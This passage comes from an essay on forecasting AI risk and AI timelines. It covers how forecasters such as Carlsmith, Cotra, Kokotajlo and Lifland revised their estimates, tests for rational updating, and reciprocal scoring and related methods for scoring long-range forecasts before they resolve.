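Carlsmith's method has some protection against this. His six premises give seven mutually exclusive outcomes, because the argument can fail at any of the six steps or the catastrophe can happen. On his numbers, the chance of failure is 35% at the first step, 13% at the second, 31% at the third, 7% at the fourth, 8% at the fifth and 0.3% at the sixth. Before rounding, these and the 5% for catastrophe add up to 100%. Multiplying probabilities in this way always gives that total, so Carlsmith couldn't raise the probability of one outcome without lowering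 others, as Tetlock's experts could.

The individual steps have no such protection. Carlsmith spent many pages on how AI systems might come to seek power and why people might fail to stop them, and that effort could have made the fourth and fifth premises seem more likely than they are. This would fit with the superforecasters' much lower probabilities for those premises, but they could equally well have been too attached to the status quo, or too reluctant to imagine a world in which the first three premises had come true. Nobody knows whether the upward or the downward error is larger, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

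### Arguments that others can use

Carlsmith's long effort clearly produced an argument that other people could examine premise by premise. Twelve reviewers and 21 superforecasters could say which premises they rejected, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) later matched its own claims to his premises. A 5% risk estimate alone would have given them much less to evaluate.

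There is no evidence yet that the effort Carlsmith put into his forecast made it more accurate. The report doesn't give the estimate he would have made after an hour, so the later one can't be compared with it. Careful study of the report didn't bring people closer to one answer either, since Samotsvety and the superforecasters ended up about as far apart as they might have been without reading it. The first two premises could be settled long before 2070, but Carlsmith and the superforecasters largely agree about those. They disagree most about the fourth and fifth, which can be tested only if someone builds and deploys the systems that Carlsmith is worried about.

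## Repeated revision of forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

Carlsmith roughly doubled his estimate of AI risk within about a year and published no reasons for the change. Some people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive have publicly revised their dates many times, usually explaining why. In the Good Judgment Project, skilled forecasters tended to make small, frequent updates, but they were working on questions that would soon be resolved. Forecasters of AI timelines get at least as much news, but their question has not yet been resolved.

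### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on "biological anchors" for AI timelines. She used estimates of the brain's computing power to guess how large a transformative AI model would have to be, used trends in existing models to work out how much training it would need, and asked when a developer could afford that training. Her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days.

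By 2022 Cotra's median had moved to about 2040, and she gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had thought more about what a transformative system would need to do. She had assumed it would need to do almost everything that remote workers do, especially in science, but she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough. For example, if ten years of work remain before AI can automate science, automated researchers that speed up the field tenfold would cut the wait to one year.

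Her second reason, which followed from the first, was that systems that only accelerate AI research might not need the ability to learn complex new skills quickly. She had expected AI to need this ability, which seemed expensive to train. She was also influenced by new evidence that AI had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters had predicted.

Cotra could have reached the first two conclusions in 2020, so much of the ten-year change corrected her original reasoning. She credited conversations with other researchers for both, which makes this one of the clearer cases of discussion changing a long-range forecast. The change was probably in the right direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the report's disputed assumptions have held up, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

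One of Cotra's updates shows that it can be hard to tell whether a piece of evidence should make a forecast earlier or later. In 2022, researchers found that developers should train a model of a given size on more data than previously thought (the "Chinchilla" result). Cotra had based the size of her model on a comparison with the brain, so the result meant more training and a later date. One commenter objected that the old way of training still worked, so a more efficient one could only bring AI closer. Another explained that the result delays AI if the forecaster holds the model's size fixed, and hastens it if the forecaster holds its performance fixed.

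Commenters also checked whether Cotra's probabilities were consistent with one another. Her forecasts, including a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, implied a 23% chance of it arriving between 2036 and 2040 if it hadn't arrived by 2036, but only a 20% chance in the ten years after 2040 if it hadn't arrived by then. Cotra replied that spending on AI can't keep growing so fast forever, and progress should slow when that growth stops. One commenter agreed but thought nobody could be sure this would happen right around 2040. Forecasters can make this kind of check at any horizon because they don't need to know the outcome.

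### The authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it, have forecast AI timelines for years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) collects their past median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence will arrive, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows the main changes that the forecasters explained, with Cotra's for comparison.

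| Forecaster | Period | Median | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 to 2022 | 2050 → 2040 | Further thought, some new evidence |
| Lifland | 2021 to July 2022 | 2060 → 2050 | New evidence (benchmark scores) |
| Lifland | Mid-2024 to December 2024 | 2035 → 2032 | Early results of his own model, one benchmark |
| Kokotajlo | January to February 2025 | 2027 → 2028 | A colleague's argument |
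| Lifland | April to July 2025 | 2031 → 2033 | Model corrections, some new evidence |
| Lifland | July to November 2025 | 2033 → 2035 | A new model |
| Both | January to April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Mostly new evidence (coding) |

The largest change, which is not in the table, was in Kokotajlo's median, which moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by that November. The language model GPT-3 came out in between, but Lifland and colleagues don't say what caused the change. They inferred the 2050 median from a 40% chance by 2040, and the 2030 median was for a "point of no return", which could come before general AI. Some of the 20-year difference may therefore reflect a different question. Changes of definition are a problem throughout these histories. According to Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, a different definition of powerful AI can double or triple the median wait for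 someone who expects it within a few years.

Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he moved his forecast from 2050 to 2038 by January 2024, or to 2035 a few months later. He thinks the second change came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had discounted such people's views because he thought those who work on AI tend to expect it too soon. He may have learned from well-informed colleagues or drifted towards his friends' opinions, and the record can't show which.

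The changes in April 2026 are better documented. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) rely heavily on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. They had estimated that it was doubling every 5.5 months. After new test results, a new version of METR's measure and further analysis, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

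Kokotajlo and Lifland's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings of the time horizon, or six months at his new rate, so about a third of his 18-month revision could have come from a judgement about what the milestone requires.

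### The update of summer 2026

The AI Futures Project's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again. A reader commenting on the project's blog put Kokotajlo's new median for general AI at November 2028. The team had added two more ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

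A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. If U is the uplift now, A the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and D the doubling time, the wait is:

Wait = D × log₂[(A − 1)/(U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. They give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. But estimates of the present uplift differ widely. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4. With the other numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of about 44 months, and 4 gives about 13 months.

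All three methods produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had supplied the inputs, because the same forecasters chose the parameters for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried to set the parameters before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

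The forecasts of takeoff changed for similar reasons. The team corrected its model to include the time needed to train a new AI system after researchers find a better method, which slowed takeoff somewhat. New evidence from an evaluation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising experiments, suggested a faster takeoff. It led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, while Kokotajlo kept his at 3.0. Lifland had earlier commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that using 2.1 in Kokotajlo's version would lengthen the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. All the forecasters then used their judgement to adjust the model's takeoff to be faster, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production.

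The team also clarified that the new dates are for development that goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some forecasters had already been assuming this and others hadn't thought much about it, so the new medians aren't strictly comparable with the old ones.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have shared their evidence and a model for years, but they still publish separate forecasts. Lifland attributed part of the gap between their dates for an automated coder to a "pure vibes-level difference": Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding will lead to one by 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer.

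### The Metaculus question

Metaculus has asked since 2020 when someone will announce the first general AI system. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that the community's median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020 but had since fallen to 2031. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported that it was February 2033 on 4 September 2026, so the median had moved about two years later while AI advanced very quickly.

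The move to a later date could reflect slow progress in robotics rather than a lower opinion of AI in general, because a single system must pass several tests to count, including assembling a model car with a robot. Changes in who is forecasting could also move the median. The median comes with no stated cause for its revisions, so nobody can sort them into evidence, correction and further thought, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with theirs.

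### Criticism of the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objected above all to the curve used for the growth of AI's time horizon. *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes T months, the time needed for N doublings is:

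T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ᴺ)

The total never exceeds 10T, however large N is. With a first doubling of 5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 50 months. The starting time horizon then has little effect on when an AI reaches the target. An AI that needs 10 doublings takes about 33 months. One that starts with a time horizon a thousand times shorter needs 20 doublings and takes about 44 months. With ordinary exponential growth, they would take 50 and 100 months.

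Lifland at first disputed the charge that the model hardly responded to AI's current abilities, pointing to medians that ranged from 2027 to 2035. He later agreed that it gave unreasonable results when the starting time horizon was very low. He had already released a revised version that June, which titotal thought addressed some of the objections but not most. Lifland and his co-authors also defended publishing a flawed model, because they thought it was the least bad one available and that publishing it would let other people find its mistakes.

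Other readers took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that in several places it demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier experiment with the code that set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero, because it looked suspicious, but missed several of the problems that titotal found. Titotal noted that the program was only about 300 lines long, so a reader looking for serious errors can miss them even in a simple model.

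The scrutiny clearly improved the reasoning, but its effect on the forecast's accuracy is much harder to judge. The corrections helped move Lifland's median for general AI from 2031 to 2033 that July, as did evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later, largely because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

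The forecast dates then moved closer to the original ones in response to the news of 2026. The two versions of the criticised model had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that at 75% of that pace the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. If it does arrive then, the criticised model will have been closer than its more careful successor. That could happen if the criticised model had errors in both directions and the critics removed mainly those that made the date too early.

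In April 2025, Lifland forecast that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2030, later than the dates from either version of his model, partly because he suspected the model had undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than the model's date, but he is judging one forecast by another because no superhuman coder has arrived.

### Can a forecaster foresee the next revision?

Revisions can be tested before the outcome is known by checking whether the forecaster could have predicted their direction. A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to do so, because the possible increases and decreases in her forecast must balance. One sceptic in the 2023 debate realised that expecting to raise a forecast later is a reason to raise it now.

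Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a test from this that an outsider can apply without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected total movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

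E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

To prove the result for a single step, let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's, so that E[q] = p. The expected squared change is E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p². The expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) − (E[q] − E[q²]), which is also E[q²] − p² because E[q] = p. Adding up the steps gives the general result.

Suppose a forecaster's probability p of transformative AI by some date goes from 10% to 30%, then to 15%, then to 35%. The movement is 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.2² = 0.1025. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), should have fallen by that amount, but it rose from 0.09 to 0.2275.

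The equation holds only on average, so the path from 10% to 35% could belong to a rational forecaster who received surprising news. Suppose a rational person at 10% will soon see evidence that moves her to 30% with probability one third, and otherwise to 0%. Her expected movement and her expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.02. If she goes to 30%, though, her uncertainty rises by 0.12, and an observer who saw only that case would wrongly suspect her of overreacting. Only a large number of paths could show that someone moves too much.

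The same equation limits how much a rational forecaster should expect to update over a long horizon. If she starts at 8%, she should expect total movement of 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736, by the time the question resolves. Moving two percentage points every quarter until 2100 would add up to about 0.118, which exceeds that amount even without the final jump to 0% or 100%. Moving one point per quarter would add up to only 0.03. A forecaster who shifts a 2100 forecast by several points every few months is therefore probably reacting to noise.

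Nearly every change that Kokotajlo and Lifland made to their forecasts before 2025 was towards an earlier date. Lifland's forecast moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. An observer in 2024 might have suspected that he should move straight to an even earlier date. But the next two changes were towards later dates, so anyone who had acted on the pattern in early 2025 would have been wrong about both.

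The test also requires probabilities for a fixed event and date, because a rational forecaster's median can drift predictably. If transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median date moves one year later for each year it doesn't arrive. The forecast histories contain few such probabilities. In 2021, Lifland gave just over a 10% chance of AI by 2036. He gave about 20% in 2022, and his early 2026 median of January 2035 implies a probability slightly above 50%. Even these figures mix forecasts of transformative AI with forecasts of general AI.

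Adding more forecasters wouldn't help much, because Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and the Metaculus community all answered roughly the same question and reacted to the same new models, so their revisions are far from independent. Uncertainty about that question might also rise again. The AI Futures Project said that another year's data should, on average, narrow the range of dates for the automated coder, but that the range could easily widen, especially if AI seems to be taking longer, because the probability then spreads over more years.

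### Carlsmith on predictable updating

Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies the rule to fear of AI. Capable systems such as GPT-4 made the danger feel more real to him, although he had long expected AI to become capable. He thought many people would go through something similar, because they accept in the abstract that very powerful AI may be coming but don't feel worried until they see it. If they can already tell that seeing it would make them much more worried, and they think they are likely to see it, they should be more worried now.

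The argument doesn't justify everyone raising their forecasts. Someone who thinks the risk is low should mostly expect reassuring evidence, with a small chance of something alarming. Carlsmith's rise from 5% to above 10% is also compatible with the rule, because a consistent forecaster at 5% can assign up to a 50% chance to one day reaching 10%. The rise therefore doesn't show that his first estimate was careless.

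His advice is a form of deliberation that suits long horizons, because forecasters can imagine future evidence today. But it depends on their predicting their own reactions well, which the participants in the 2023 debate struggled to do. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a forecast is accurate. Someone who writes down 8% and ignores all news until 2100 passes every year until the outcome is known, because her forecast doesn't move and her uncertainty doesn't fall.

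### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Individual forecasters' records of their past views have gaps and changing definitions, and the forecasters only partly remember their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to collect forecasts more systematically. It repeatedly surveys computer scientists, economists, people who work on AI in industry and policy, and superforecasters over three years. The questions cover AI's abilities, adoption and effects on society, and panelists explain their answers.

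In mid-2025 the panelists gave probabilities for how much AI will have affected the world by 2040, using Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their impact. The institute asked about this again in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters had come to expect a larger impact.

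Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, so an upward revision might be an overdue correction, or it might be an overreaction to an exciting nine months. The panel's forecasts don't yet show which it is. As with Lifland and Kokotajlo, the revisions respond to the same news, so even hundreds of them provide something close to a single observation. The panel's advantage will grow if it keeps asking identically worded questions, because a series of predictable upward revisions would be evidence of a shared bias.

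Nobody can score the forecasts of AI's impact until 2040. The panel's shorter-range questions can be scored much sooner, but the people who do well on them may not be the best long-range forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers a separate survey, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. This is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

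### Nearer signs of progress

Frequent updating is useful because a forecaster who checks near-term signs can quickly learn that AI is moving faster than expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March she was guessing more than 100 hours for the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

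Her forecast for the larger question ended up unchanged. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and other forecasters told her that this seemed a bit high. After the news about Opus 4.6, 10% felt about right to her again. The news had apparently offset the criticism, but how much weight each deserved was a matter of intuition.

In August she checked ten other predictions, with help from two AI models, and published the results in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five easier tasks by December, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. With more than four months left, AI had done or probably done three of the easier tasks, including solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also done one of the harder tasks "in spirit",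 by proving new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, though it perhaps could not write the paper, and it was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she didn't think she should mechanically raise her probability that AI will automate its own research. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are also the easiest for AI. Her caution is sensible, but it leaves open what a forecaster should do instead. Too much caution would make next year's forecast too low again, while reacting to the milestones would only add noise if they are a poor guide.

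Different signs of progress can also suggest different timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some easily checked software tasks that take people years or decades, but 90% of the time only on tasks that take hours or days. A forecaster who relied on the first figure would expect full automation of AI research much sooner than one who relied on the second. The post puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%, but calls such guesses "reflectively unstable", meaning that more thought could easily change them.

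Timelines forecasts could be scored when an automated coder arrives, perhaps within a few years, but that single result would provide little evidence about takeover. In the comments below a forum copy of the history by Lifland and colleagues, a reader asked Kokotajlo how his probability of doom had changed. He answered that he doesn't track it nearly as closely as timelines and takeoff speeds. Over the past few years, he had seen mostly bad news about how governments and companies handle AI, and on average good news about technical safety work. He usually says that the two roughly cancel out.

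## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Nobody can fully score a forecast of AI takeover by 2100 until the century ends, but organisers can score related predictions much sooner, such as answers to cruxes, which are questions about the next few years. Organisers can also ask people to predict what other forecasters believe, or what someone will believe after studying a question for longer, and check the answers within days or weeks.

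### How reciprocal scoring works

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and paying each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The payment shrinks with the square of the prediction's distance from that median.

Suppose the person who gives AI takeover an 8% chance joins Team A and thinks Team B's median is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. If she answers 8%, she will miss by 6 points or by 2, for an average squared miss of 20. If she answers 4%, she will miss by 2 points either way, for an average squared miss of 4. So 4% is her best answer, even though she believes the chance is 8%. Answering 8% would be best only if she expected Team B's median to be 8% on average.

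Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Any answer they all give is stable, because a forecaster who switches alone loses the prize, so they could all answer zero and win with no effort.

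Honest effort becomes the only stable choice if Anna always does the serious modelling, Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, and the prize is worth the work. All three must also expect that anyone who works hard will reach the same answer. This assumption is doubtful for AI risk. In the 2023 debate, both groups worked for weeks, but the sceptics finished with a median of 0.12% and the concerned group with a median of 20%. Even if Bob knows that Anna has worked hard, he needs to know her group to tell which median she will be closer to.

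Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If α is how much a forecaster cares about being right and π is the size of the prize for matching the others, her best forecast is:

f = (α × her own estimate + π × her prediction of the others' average) / (α + π)

If everyone's evidence is unbiased and a forecaster knows nothing about the others except that they have similar evidence, her own estimate is also her best prediction of theirs, so she reports it honestly. But suppose she believes 8%, expects the others to average 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize for matching their average as about telling the truth. She will report (8 + 3 × 2)/4, or 3.5%. A bigger prize would pull her report closer to 2%.

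### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about things such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York on 30 June, less than four weeks away. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by forecasting accurately, and another by matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group entered a lottery for the prizes and knew that nobody would score its forecasts. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

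The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so more negative numbers are better. (The unscored group's own median is below zero because a few very poor forecasters raised its average error.)

| Group | Error in best estimate | Error across the full range | Median time for ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
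| Scored on the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

People scored on how closely they matched the superforecasters did about as well as people scored on the outcome, and both groups did better than people who weren't scored. On the second measure, which also covers the ranges people gave around their best estimates, scoring on the outcome worked slightly better. The scored groups typically spent less than a minute more per question than the unscored group, so the promise of a score seems to have helped without adding much time. The instructions may account for part of the difference, because they asked the unscored group to answer as if chatting with friends.

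The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people when they have an accurate panel to match. The instructions advised participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, since superforecasters were known to be very accurate. That advice was reasonable for a question about the price of oil in a few weeks, but nobody could honestly give it for a question about AI takeover, because no panel has a record on such questions.

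In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method on questions that would never resolve. They asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams worked for two weeks without contacting each other. Their rankings of the policies by lives saved were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83.

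The forecasts that assumed no new policies could be compared with what happened, and they were much too low. The median forecast was about 280,000 deaths in 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 in 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by 29 September. The median forecaster had given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole of 2021. The pandemic may simply have taken an unlikely turn, but the two teams' close agreement on policies did not prevent a large error about the pandemic itself.

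The policy rankings are harder to check. Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings did relatively little, but it generally found weaker effects for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues note that their version of the order was stricter than many of the rules and recommendations American authorities adopted. Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, writes that even a perfect match with the research wouldn't impress him much, because forecasters could find the best paper on the subject and copy its results. Two teams that both did this would also agree with each other.

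### Errors that both teams share

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for guessing the consensus, so it can't correct an error that both teams make. Suppose everyone's evidence leads to forecasts that are 10 percentage points too high, and noise typically adds another 10 points of error. Each person's typical error is then √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 points. If a larger prize makes people work hard enough to halve the variance of the noise, the typical error falls to √(100 + 50), or 12.2 points. With unlimited effort it would fall only to 10 points, even though each team would then predict the other's median perfectly and win the largest possible prize.

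Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect their colleagues to be biased. Superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, so the best way to predict their forecasts should be to look for the truth. But some participants in the COVID-19 tournament aimed for the consensus. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%. One reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four suspected the other team of bias.

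Superforecasters are also known to have made a shared error about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those in the 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. A participant who had correctly seen how fast AI was improving might have put the chance at 50%. Reciprocal scoring against the superforecasters would still have given the best possible score to a forecast of 2.3%. On a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), scoring against the actual outcome gives 1.91 for the 2.3% forecast and 0.5 for a 50% forecast.

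The method also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for articles, but an original argument about AI may be much harder to find. If each person has only a 1% chance of thinking of it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 61%. Anyone who does think of it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

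Laziness and cheating seem easier to control. The organisers can require everyone to contribute to the team's discussion. To stop friends from agreeing on a number in advance, they can keep members anonymous or add more teams.

In a 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues describe such scores as a "silver standard". They would trust the scores only where they have been shown to reduce noise, reduce bias or predict something that can be checked. They planned to pair every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that teams would learn within days how well they had predicted each other's forecasts. This would give forecasters practice and quick feedback, which Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. But forecasters could become very good at predicting other teams' forecasts without learning anything about AI takeover.

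### People who predict others well

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what experts and superforecasters would answer, so they had no reason to misreport their own beliefs to match other people's answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The table uses figures from Hadshar to compare the median AI risk forecasts of the top fifth of predictors in each group with the whole group's.

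| AI risk | All superforecasters | Best predictors among them (16) | All AI experts | Best predictors among them (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If skill at predicting people is correlated with skill at predicting events, this is a reason to favour the lower estimates. Hadshar mentions evidence that the two skills are correlated on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

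The pattern has several other possible explanations. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Experts who already agreed with the superforecasters would also find their answers easier to guess, which may be why the five experts who predicted best gave such low estimates themselves.

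People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which may explain Karger and colleagues' finding that the most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk. If the organisers measured errors in percentage points, this mistake would have lowered worried people's scores far more than unworried people's. Someone who believes the risk is 20% and guesses that the superforecasters' median is 10% is off by almost 10 points, because the true median was 0.38%. Someone who believes the risk is 0.01% and guesses that the median is also 0.01% is off by less than 0.4 points, even though the true median is 38 times as high as the guess.

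In the tournament's short-range results, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with risk estimates. If general forecasting skill explained the pattern, people who were more accurate on those questions would probably have given lower risk estimates too. The questions that resolve in 2030 will be a better test, because they will show whether people who predicted their colleagues well in 2022 were also better at predicting events eight years ahead.

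### Predicting the result of longer research

In a small experiment on the forecasting site Foretold, participants predicted the conclusions of one trusted researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who was known for checking the factual claims in books. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the industrial revolution, and added an eleventh about the book's overall reliability. One claim was that Britain's laws before industrialisation favoured industry more than those of continental Europe did.

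Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and then estimated how likely she would think it was after ten more hours of research. She gave probabilities for a range of possible answers instead of a single number. Forecasters then predicted the estimate she would give after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. They didn't know which claims she would study, so they had a reason to work on all of them. Finally, she studied eight randomly chosen claims for six hours in total.

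One group of forecasters consisted of 19 people recruited largely through effective altruism events and forecasting sites, and the other of paid workers from an online platform. The organisers averaged each group's predictions and scored them with a logarithmic rule, under which zero is perfect. The first group scored about −0.5, roughly what someone would get for giving a 70% chance to something that then happened. The online workers scored about −4, which is like giving it 5%. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about as poorly.

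The first group therefore came much closer to her researched conclusions than her own three-minute judgments had. But its work cost about 20% more than hers, counting the value of everyone's time. Per unit of cost, the forecasters provided about 73% as much information as she did, so it would have been cheaper to have her research the claims directly. The method might still be useful for a large number of claims. An organiser could ask for predictions on 100 claims and have a researcher check only eight, as long as the prizes were large enough to keep people interested.

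Most of the first group's improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. Later forecasters may have added little because they could see the existing average and stayed close to it, or because one of the best forecasters usually went first. The organisers also suggested that averaging two or three people's ranges might have been enough to correct the overconfidence in Van Nostrand's quick estimates.

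The organisers called the project an exploration and didn't claim it was a rigorous experiment. They added the online workers afterwards, and those workers put in less effort and didn't know who would judge the claims. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources and arguments, but not their probabilities, before reaching her conclusions, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were trying to predict.

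The experiment measured whether other people can predict the result of an inquiry. It didn't measure whether that result is true, because the organisers treated Van Nostrand's conclusions as the correct answers. It also didn't fully test predictions of what she would conclude after ten hours of work. Her answers stayed consistent when she spent three more hours on each of two claims, but nobody compared the forecasts with a ten-hour conclusion.

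The same method could show whether a hundred hours of study would change a forecast of AI takeover in a predictable direction. If so, the forecaster could make the change now and skip most of the work. The 2023 debate suggests that such predictions may often be easy but not very useful. The sceptics' median barely moved, so anyone who predicted no change would have been nearly right but learned almost nothing about the risk.

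### Markets that pay early

More recent proposals try to make prediction markets pay participants before the outcome is known. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a design by Srinivasan and colleagues in which people report their probabilities one after another. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the earlier participants are paid according to how well they predicted the last report. If the chance of closing is 10% each time, the market receives ten reports on average.

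No forecaster knows whether she will be the last to report, so each has a reason to report as if someone better informed might follow. A rational forecaster can't foresee which way a better-informed, equally rational person will move from her estimate, so her honest probability is her best prediction of that person's report. The incentive to report honestly fails if she expects later forecasters to be biased, and reciprocal scoring has the same weakness.

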